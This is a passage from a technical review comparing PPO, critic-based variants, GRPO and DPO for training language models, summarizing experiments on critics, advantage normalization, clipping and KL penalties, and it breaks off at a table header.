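The researchers tuned the other settings for PPO, so the comparison did not favour VinePPO. Each increase in the number of continuations, from one to three and then to nine, improved accuracy and made training faster overall. Removing the critic saved 112 GB of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods, which matters when hard problems with checkable answers are scarce.

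This is good evidence that more accurate values help, although it does not show whether the improvement comes from better credit for each step or from a better baseline. The method is hard to extend to long responses. For a solution of ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from the start of each step produces about 50 times as much text as the solution. With 100 steps, it produces about 450 times as much.

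### A critic that adds up changes

TPPO keeps a learned critic but changes how it produces its predictions. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value of a partial response is the probability of success. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 and the model writes a token that is three times as common at that point in successful responses as in failed ones. The log-odds rise from 0 to $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and the chance of success becomes 0.75. An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number $f(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability:

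$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big).$$

Training still uses only the final result, with the cross-entropy loss common in classification. Each number affects all the later predictions, so it receives a training signal from all of them. The learned numbers may not match the true changes in log-odds.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of maths problems. Their comparison included SPPO, whose critic predicts only one value for the whole prompt. The scores are average accuracies in per cent:

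| Starting model | Responses per prompt | GRPO | PPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | – | 37.4 | 37.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | – | 54.0 | 55.4 | 64.1 |

With eight responses per prompt, TPPO gained 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO. The critic's accuracy on the direction of changes improved much less. When the researchers trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy with the same loss, accuracy was 52.71% for TPPO's critic and 50.70% for the standard one, with slightly overlapping 95% confidence intervals. During reinforcement learning, the gap was 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints, partly because the standard critic got worse.

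Such small improvements in direction probably don't explain the whole gain in maths. TPPO's predictions were also closer to the measured values at every point in a response, which makes them a better baseline. Another cause may be that they are limited to the range from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives a correct answer a positive advantage and a wrong one a negative advantage. A standard critic can predict a value such as 1.3, which gives even a correct answer an advantage of −0.3.

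The researchers report that the sign of the advantage was correct 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO. At $\lambda = 1$, this improvement has to come from predictions that no longer leave the range, or from cases where the measured advantage was exactly zero, since any nonzero estimate then counts as an error. Better judgement of individual steps cannot produce it. Giving PPO's ordinary critic a bounded output and the cross-entropy loss improved its accuracy, but not to TPPO's level.

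### How an inaccurate critic can still help

A critic can miss every change within a response and still remove most of the noise. Suppose a model solves half the problems in its training set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The noise in the policy gradient depends on the average squared advantage:

| Baseline | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Average over all problems | 0.25 |
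| One other response to the same problem | 0.18 |
| Average of 15 other responses to the same problem | 0.096 |
| Critic that predicts each problem's exact success rate | 0.09 |

The critic in the last row gives the same prediction at every token of a response, so it contains no information about which steps were good. It still does slightly better than a group of 16 responses, and it needs only one response per problem, so the other 15 can go to different problems.

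This explains an apparent conflict in the VinePPO measurements. The critic that ranked steps at near-chance accuracy had an *explained variance* of 0.7 to 0.9, a standard sign of a well-trained critic. Explained variance is the share of variation in the critic's target that its predictions explain. In the example, the constant predictions would have an explained variance of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, because most of the variation is between problems.

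Explained variance can also be misleading when the targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions, which are easy to predict whether or not they are accurate. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* describes runs with such targets in which explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. Measuring against the actual rewards avoids this problem.

SPPO's results also suggest that PPO's standard critic worked mainly as a baseline for each prompt. SPPO makes no predictions for partial responses, yet it scored higher than PPO in three of TPPO's four comparisons and was within 1.5 points of it in all four.

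Bootstrapping makes the critic's errors within a response more harmful, because a prediction that rises after a mistake can directly reward the mistake.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the comparison with GRPO

Open-Reasoner-Zero shows that PPO can train long reasoning using the critic only as a baseline. Hu and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 and trained Qwen2.5 base models with up to 32 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The critic started from the same base model as the policy, with a randomly initialized output layer. Rewards and response lengths rose steadily in models of four sizes.

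Hu and colleagues compared their largest model with one that DeepSeek had trained from the same base using GRPO. Theirs scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond after a tenth as many training steps. However, the two projects differed in much more than the critic. Hu and colleagues had assembled about 129,000 problems of their own, and for the last 100 steps they trained only on some 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. The number of steps is also a poor measure of compute, because each of their steps used 8,192 responses. The comparison shows that PPO was competitive in a large run, but not that the critic was the reason.

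The critic did not reduce sampling either, since the model wrote 64 responses to every prompt. For each response, the average reward of the other 63 would have been nearly as good a baseline as the exact success rate, with an average squared advantage only 1.6% higher. If the critic helped, it did so mostly by distinguishing parts of the same response, such as the repetitive passages its developers wanted it to detect.

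### Training a better critic

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* makes the case for a critic with only one response per prompt. Its recipe, BPCO, combines DPPO's limit on policy change with decoupled and length-adaptive GAE. It also makes two changes to common practice. One is to restrict the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. If $z$ is the critic's raw output, its prediction is

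$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

The other is to stop normalizing the advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from every advantage and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a model solves 99% of its problems and the critic correctly predicts 0.99. Correct answers then have an advantage of 0.01 and wrong ones −0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes every advantage about ten times as large. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* argues that this turns small errors into large updates just when the policy should be settling down. That explanation may be incomplete, because optimizers such as AdamW cancel much of any slow change in the gradient's size. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage negative.

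The researchers developed the recipe on the same kind of stability test they had used for DPPO. PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$, when its critic served only as a baseline, while DPPO was stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable, and bounding the critic's predictions restored stability. The instability attributed to critics can therefore come from the policy's loss or the critic's output layer, and developers can change both without removing the critic.

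They then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 maths problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. For the group baseline, they used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, with 16 responses per prompt. All the methods used DPPO's loss and the same total number of responses. BPCO reached a higher training reward and higher AIME 2025 accuracy than Dr. GRPO. It also beat a critic-based method that lacked only BPCO's bounded predictions and unnormalized advantages. With models of up to 30 billion parameters, BPCO matched or exceeded the group baseline.

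This comparison isolates the choice of advantage estimate better than Open-Reasoner-Zero does. But BPCO's batches covered 16 times as many different problems as Dr. GRPO's, so some of the benefit may come from greater variety instead of better credit for individual tokens. That variety is itself an advantage of using a critic, because a group baseline needs at least two responses to each prompt.

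The critic can also use information that the policy must not see, such as the correct answer, because developers discard the critic after training. Such a critic is called *privileged*. The answer does not depend on the model's next token, so using it in a baseline does not bias the gradient. In the small test, the privileged critic made training faster, but accuracy on AIME 2025 began to fall sooner, a sign of overfitting.

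### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

The broadest comparison is the Scale AI study by Wei and colleagues, which includes more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss but estimated advantages differently. The runs covered two control tasks, maths, and computer terminal work of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

Their formula for an estimator's expected cosine with the true gradient, $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, implies that a critic should help most when the batch size $B$ is small. If PPO is better with small batches but has a lower *alignment* $c$, GRPO overtakes it at

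$$B^* = \frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2}.$$

In the earlier example, this gives a crossover of 1,500 responses. If less bootstrapping raised PPO's alignment from 0.8 to 0.95 and its noise scale $\nu$ from 100 to 200, the crossover would rise to about 7,200.

The language-model results broadly follow this pattern. The table gives average test scores in per cent for GRPO and for PPO with two settings of $\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping:

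| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

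The best version of PPO led GRPO in maths by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes, and on terminal tasks by up to 5.9 points. The two were tied at the largest batch sizes. PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$, which relies much more on the critic, trailed GRPO in maths by 2.0 points at 1,024 responses and 1.2 points at 4,096.

In the control tasks, the researchers checked the explanation by estimating the true gradient from about two million runs. The formula predicted the measured cosines closely, with a typical error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum, where the task is to swing up a pole. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's. Its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons, so in the other 24 the critic worsened the direction without reducing the noise.

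The critic was more useful on longer tasks. As the length of HalfCheetah episodes rose from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. On Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO grew from 4 to 65,536 over the same range of lengths. With less bootstrapping, PPO still led on 200-action HalfCheetah episodes at the largest batch size tested. GRPO and PPO also reached parity at a larger batch size on terminal tasks than on maths, but the two settings differ in too many ways to attribute this to length alone.

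Several features of the study limit what it says about language models:

- **Privileged critics.** The critics saw the reference solution in maths, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal. In maths, hiding this information changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points, even though the critic's explained variance at the last token fell from 0.97 to 0.53. The researchers report no such check for terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest.
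- **One training run per terminal setting.** The published error ranges cover repeated evaluations of one trained model, not differences between training runs. A lead of 5.9 points is large compared with those ranges, but another run could give a different lead.
- **Different group sizes.** PPO used one response per prompt, while GRPO usually used 16. With batches of four in maths, GRPO had just two responses to each of two problems, and a pair with equal rewards taught it nothing. A separate check found that 16 was close to GRPO's best group size for large batches, so this choice probably didn't decide the results there.

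### The compute trade-off

A critic saves compute overall if training it takes less compute than it saves by reducing the number of responses. On terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach a similar score, 32.9%. PPO's figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run gives 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

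The saving depends on a fixed schedule of 200 training steps. GRPO used four times as many responses in each step, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether it could have reached the same score with less compute by using smaller batches and more steps. At the largest terminal batch, the critic no longer saved compute, because GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less.

Generating text took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on terminal tasks, so a method that needs fewer responses could save a lot of compute. The estimates exclude the CPUs that run the terminal environments. CPU use grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses, so counting it would increase PPO's savings at small batch sizes. In maths, where critic pretraining took only about half a GPU-hour, PPO was again more efficient at small compute budgets. At larger budgets, GRPO with batches of 1,024 reached the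 highest average score of any run and used less compute than every run with larger batches.

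## Experiments that remove parts of PPO from RLHF

Ahmadian and colleagues removed PPO's parts from RLHF one after another and found that training on short texts got no worse. Other groups kept nearly all of those parts and trained good models on similar data after getting certain details right. Reconciling these results requires looking at how well PPO worked in each experiment.

### Removing bootstrapping, clipping and the ratio

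Ahmadian and colleagues used two public sets of human preferences. TL;DR is the set of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and HH is Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues. Ahmadian's team trained the open model Pythia-6.9B on both sets and Llama-7B on HH. The reward included a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue, and every algorithm made two updates per batch.

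The first experiment varied GAE's $\lambda$ while training Llama on HH. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline, and fell with each reduction, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the final reward has a weight of only 0.001 ten tokens before the end, so the critic supplies nearly all the credit. Because 0.5 and 0 are extreme values, the comparison that matters in practice is between 1 and the usual setting of 0.95.

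Ahmadian and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF gradients have little noise, but a bad critic would produce the same ordering. The result shows that this critic's errors did more harm than the noise it removed would have done, but not how much noise there was.

Next they turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic's predictions, which did not harm learning. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Only the second of the two updates can involve clipping, so if the average covers both, clipping affected up to 10% of the loss in the second update.

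Finally, they set $\lambda$ to 1 and removed the probability ratio as well. What remains is the *vanilla policy gradient*, which still has a critic and still evaluates each token by the rewards that follow it:

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{i \ge t} R_i - V(s_t)\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Their version of REINFORCE drops the critic too. It gives every token the reward of the whole response minus $b$, the average of all rewards since training began:

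$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

### Win rates after each removal

GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries for TL;DR and the human-preferred responses for HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won. It includes two methods from outside the PPO family. RAFT fine-tunes a model on the best of its own sampled responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model or new samples.

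| Method | Samples per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| DPO | – | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points, not counting variation between training runs. The vanilla policy gradient's lead over PPO is therefore uncertain on TL;DR, where it is 2.8 points, but clear on HH, where it is 7.2 and 20.3 points. Removing clipping did not change the reward much, so most of the lead on HH probably comes from the change in $\lambda$.

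Replacing the critic with a running average changed the win rate by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. These differences are too small to show that REINFORCE is better, but they show that the critic did not improve the win rate. This is surprising because a running average is the same for every prompt, and even a critic that doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones usually provides a better baseline.

RLOO's baseline depends on the prompt, and with two samples it beat REINFORCE by 3.5 to 9.7 points. It also trained on twice as many responses, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the better baseline and how much from the additional data. With four samples, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but it generated about four times as much text in the same number of steps. REINFORCE with one sample is a fairer comparison, and it beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

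### Whether PPO was a strong baseline

On HH, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote very short replies:

| Method | Average reply length in tokens |
|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 47.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | 60.6 |
| DPO | 104.4 |

Some of PPO's low win rate may be due to bias in GPT-4's judgments. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare those judgments with people's, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* found that its models' win rates rose with the length of their summaries. But a 16-token reply may be less helpful than a longer one. Bias in the judge also does not fully explain PPO's results, because PPO scored lower than the simpler policy-gradient methods on the reward model that all of them were trained against.

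The bias toward stopping early that Yuan and colleagues found in long reasoning could explain PPO's short replies. That bias disappears at $\lambda = 1$, and replies from the vanilla policy gradient were more than twice as long as PPO's. Without measurements of the critic's predictions, this explanation remains a guess.

The N+ researchers' results strengthen the suspicion that Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO was weak. They also trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. They kept clipping at 0.2, $\lambda$ at 0.95 and a critic copied from the reward model, and they made four updates per batch. The two win rates are not directly comparable, because the N+ researchers used GPT-3.5 as the judge and trained on a million responses, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO would have trained on about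 307,000 (600 batches of 512). Still, full PPO can evidently do much better than 67.6% on this task, and perhaps as well as RLOO did.

Two studies compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and got opposite results. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama-2-7B on HH with both methods. PPO's response won 42% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. In Ahmadian and colleagues' results, DPO's win rate with Llama was 29.9 points above PPO's. The base models and evaluation details differ, but such a large reversal suggests that something was wrong with PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment.

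These doubts don't affect the finding about clipping, because it comes from comparing versions of the same program, including versions with $\lambda$ at 1, where training worked well. The finding applies to short responses and two updates per batch, and not to the maths runs in which Qi and colleagues saw training collapse without a limit on policy change. The doubts also don't affect the evidence that plain REINFORCE can train a good summarizer, since that result doesn't depend on PPO's score. The experiments do not establish that a critic is useless in RLHF, or that PPO is worse than RLOO by margins close to those in the table.

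### What kept PPO from exploiting the reward model

When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 did not rate the responses as better. The model had learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its responses grew longer, its uncertainty about the next token fell, and its KL divergence from the supervised model increased. They call this failure *pattern collapse*. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue runs, PPO instead produced short replies and low rewards.

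They then tried common remedies one at a time, with 128 responses per batch and minibatches of 32. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation didn't help. Normalizing the rewards and cutting off extreme values kept training stable for a while, but the warning signs were still increasing, so they expected a later collapse. Only a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long. Changing one of the bonus's thresholds by 10% made training fail, so they recommend the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05.

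Changing PPO's clipping range had little effect and didn't stabilize training the way the KL penalty did. This agrees with the clipping result from Ahmadian and colleagues, whose simplified methods all kept the KL penalty. Clipping limits how much the policy changes within one batch, but the policy comes to exploit a reward model over many batches.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues set the old policy in the probability ratio to the reference model throughout training, as if the samples never went out of date. They expected serious damage but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Adding a KL penalty made training even more stable but the final model worse. A possible reason is that clipping then limits the total change from the start of the run.

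The critic's starting point mattered much less than it did for long reasoning, and training converged to similar results whether the critic began as a copy of the reward model or of the supervised model. Training the critic before the policy did make the early updates steadier, though. The policy's starting point was crucial, because PPO severely damaged the use of language of a model that had not had supervised fine-tuning.

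Zheng and colleagues combined the useful measures in a recipe called PPO-max, which trained a model for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's response 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On prompts that tested helpfulness, they preferred the PPO-max model's response 44% of the time and the supervised model's 30% of the time.

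These results show that PPO can work well, but not that it needs every part of the recipe. Zheng and colleagues judged the individual changes mostly from training curves, on a subset of their data and without training to the end. They also warn that a higher reward is not a reliable sign of a better model. The KL penalty, which they found most important, is not specific to PPO.

The penalty is not always sufficient either. The N+ researchers used the same weight of 0.05, along with clipping, and two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model still exploited the reward model. The KL divergence reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. Since summaries had at most 53 tokens, a divergence of 85 implies an average log-ratio of at least 1.6 per token, which means tokens were typically five times as probable as under the reference policy. The models ran words together without spaces.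 PPO raised the penalized reward higher than in the other runs, but that reward was a poor measure of summary quality, since GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to the reference ones less than 20% of the time.

### Normalizing advantages

*Advantage normalization*, also called whitening, subtracts the minibatch average from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a program earns 10 points if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and one in ten passes. The average reward is 1, but the critic predicts 3 for every program. With $\lambda = 1$, passing programs have an advantage of 7 and failing ones −3. Subtracting the average of −2 gives 9 and −1, the same values as if the critic had predicted 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of 3 then gives 3 and −0.33. Subtracting the average cancels any critic error that is the same everywhere, and dividing by the standard deviation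 makes the size of the advantages independent of the reward's scale.

Xu and colleagues measured its effect by starting from a plain version of PPO with batches of 64 and adding three changes in turn. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH and the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The programming columns give the percentage of problems solved within five attempts for APPS and within 1,000 for CodeContest.

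| Version | HH score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Plus advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Plus a larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Plus a moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

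On programming tasks, PPO improved on the supervised model only with the additions. Plain PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the supervised model it started from, and normalization recovered almost all of that loss. Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the greatest benefit, but normalization added more in all four programming columns. However, they added normalization first, when there was the most lost performance to recover, so the table doesn't show how well a large batch would have worked alone.

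On dialogue, the only one of the three tasks with a reward learned from preferences, plain PPO raised the score by 0.174, and the three changes together added only another 0.012. Even plain PPO scored well above DPO, which reached 0.611. Advantage normalization was therefore far from essential on this task, and its absence is unlikely to explain a PPO run that loses badly to DPO.

Normalization may partly compensate for a poor critic. That would fit the results of *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, which improved the critic and then stopped normalizing.

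The last change in the table gradually moves the reference policy towards the current one. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would keep the model too close to its supervised starting point on hard tasks. A moving reference also weakens the KL penalty's protection against exploiting a reward model. That protection matters less in programming, where tests determine the reward. The change made almost no difference to the dialogue score.

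### Rescaling rewards and clipping the critic

Normalizing rewards instead of advantages can change what the model learns. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* tested a procedure from the original OpenAI code that subtracts a minibatch's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back. The summaries became shorter and their win rate fell, but they were about as good as summaries of the same length produced without the procedure.

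The formula suggests a reason for the shorter summaries. A token's new reward is

$$\frac{R_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{R_t}{\sigma} + \mu\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big),$$

so every token receives the same extra amount. If all responses have 50 tokens and a final score of 3, and KL terms are negligible, then $\mu$ is 0.06 and $\sigma$ is 0.42. The extra amount is −0.08, equivalent to a charge of about 0.035 per token on the reward model's own scale. Ten more tokens would cost 0.35 of a score of 3. Whether this accounts for the whole effect is unclear, but it shows how a step meant only to stabilize training can reward brevity.

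*Value clipping* applies the idea of the clipped objective to the critic. If $V$ is the current prediction, $V_{\mathrm{old}}$ the prediction before the updates and $\hat R$ the target, the critic's loss is

$$\max\Big[(V - \hat R)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\, V_{\mathrm{old}} - \epsilon,\, V_{\mathrm{old}} + \epsilon) - \hat R\big)^2\Big].$$

Once a prediction has moved towards its target by more than $\epsilon$, its gradient is zero until the next batch. Unlike the limit on the policy's probability ratio, the effect of this limit depends on the scale of the rewards. The N+ researchers used $\epsilon = 0.2$ and show a response with a final score of 4.5. A critic that started at zero and moved by 0.2 per batch would need 23 batches to reach that score.

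There is little evidence on whether value clipping helps. Ahmadian and colleagues removed it together with policy clipping and saw no harm. Zheng and colleagues found that changes to the advantages and to the critic's loss could interfere with each other, and advised against combining many such adjustments. The N+ researchers and Xu and colleagues used value clipping but did not test removing it.

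### Results by component

The table lists the tests on preference rewards, including two results from earlier comparisons: the effect of repeated passes in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and the RLHF runs in which Qi and colleagues replaced ratio clipping with a limit on divergence. The last two rows are about the KL penalty.

| Component | Study | Effect of removing or changing it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
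| Policy clipping | Ahmadian and colleagues | Removal did no harm | Llama-7B, two updates per batch |
| Policy clipping | Zheng and colleagues | Changing the range had little effect | 7B chat model, judged from training curves |
| Policy clipping | Qi and colleagues | A divergence limit raised the reward faster and further than GRPO's clipping | Gemma 9B and Qwen3 4B, no critic |
| Probability ratio | Ahmadian and colleagues | Removal did no harm | Clipping already off, $\lambda = 1$ |
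| Bootstrapping | Ahmadian and colleagues | Removal gave the highest reward | Llama-7B, possibly a poor critic |
| Learned critic | Ahmadian and colleagues | A running average of rewards did as well or slightly better | $\lambda = 1$, one sample per prompt |
| Critic pretraining | Zheng and colleagues | Adding it steadied early training | Similar results from either starting point |
| Several passes over a batch | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | A single pass was more stable | 64 responses per batch |
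| Advantage normalization | Xu and colleagues | Score 0.706 without it, 0.716 with it | Llama-2-7B on HH; much larger effect in programming |
| Value clipping | Ahmadian and colleagues | Removal did no harm | Removed together with policy clipping |
| Reward rescaling | *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | Without it, summaries were longer and won more often | No clear difference at equal length |
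| Larger batch | Xu and colleagues | No change in the score | Llama-2-7B on HH, after normalization |
| KL penalty | Zheng and colleagues | Without it, only a carefully tuned bonus for varied output kept training stable for long | 7B chat model, judged from training curves |
| Fixed reference policy | Xu and colleagues | A moving one raised the score by 0.002 | Llama-2-7B on HH, after the other changes |

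## What replaced PPO and which parts remain

Two simpler methods replaced PPO in open work. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs neither new samples from the model nor a separate reward model. GRPO, introduced in 2024, still samples from the model but drops the critic.

### DPO: no samples and no reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, who introduced DPO, started from the formula for the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives

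$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the expression into that loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives DPO's loss:

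$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

The language model now replaces the reward model, and RLHF becomes close to supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. Without sampling, there is no rollout policy and therefore no probability ratio, advantage or critic. Of the four models PPO coordinates, only the policy and the reference policy remain.

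The savings are large. Kazemnejad and colleagues freed 112 GB by removing the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model, which works out at 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training. A frozen network in 16-bit numbers takes 2 bytes per parameter. If every network has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory | New text during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
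| PPO for RLHF | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference policy | 252 GB | Yes |
| GRPO for RLHF | Policy | Reward model, reference policy | 140 GB | Yes, several responses per prompt |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB | No |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB | Yes, several responses per prompt |

These figures exclude the memory used for intermediate results and text generation. DPO can also drop the reference policy during training, because the preference pairs are fixed and the software can compute their reference probabilities in advance.

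DPO saves computation by not sampling or scoring new responses, but this also means it can't check the responses that gain probability during training. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the preferred response's log-ratio to 2 and lowered the other's to −3. The difference is 5, so the model's implied probability that people prefer the first response is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same loss, although both responses have then become thousands of times less probable. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which PPO would sample and score with the reward model.

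### PPO won the comparison and DPO still spread

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, compared models trained with each method on several preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with leads of up to 2.5 points in maths and 1.2 in general domains, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Xu and colleagues had also found PPO ahead of DPO, while Ahmadian and colleagues found the reverse with a PPO run that was probably weak. The better-tuned comparisons therefore mostly favoured PPO, but many developers could reasonably ignore such small margins because PPO also took more compute.

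In *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert reported that some of his prominent colleagues thought the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF were mostly broken. He called the engineering behind open models "extremely fickle". DPO did not have this problem, and TRL, a popular training library, already offered seven loss functions for its DPO trainer, with more on the way. Lambert observed that the choice of algorithm usually mattered less than the choice of dataset. A small team could therefore expect to gain more from better preference data than from getting PPO to work.

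Cost and simplicity therefore explain DPO's spread better than quality does. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* reports that DPO can match or exceed PPO on sentiment control and summarization. Both tasks have short outputs, and the result doesn't conflict with PPO's small lead elsewhere.

### GRPO and DeepSeek-R1

Verifiable rewards made sampling attractive again, because a program that checks answers can score any number of new ones with almost no compute, whereas DPO learns only from pairs that already exist. These tasks no longer needed a reward model. Many recipes also dropped the KL penalty and therefore the reference policy, which left the critic as the only large network besides the policy.

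*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which removes the critic, in 2024, but the method became the common choice only after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Wei and colleagues write that R1 led the open-source community to largely abandon critics, and that developers cited lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of value predictions. A few weeks after R1, Yuan and colleagues reported that PPO with its usual settings collapsed on long reasoning, so anyone who tried ordinary PPO on such tasks had a good chance of seeing it fail.

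R1 was evidence that a model could learn to reason very well without a critic. A good critic might still have improved the results, but nobody at the time had tested this with a critic trained in the way that later proved necessary.

### What developers report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the optimizers behind their current models, and Lambert says cutting-edge research is often hidden within large technology companies. What is publicly known about current practice therefore comes mostly from developers who release their models' weights. The table lists some of the methods these developers have published.

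| Developer and method | Policy loss | Baseline | Control on the probability ratio |
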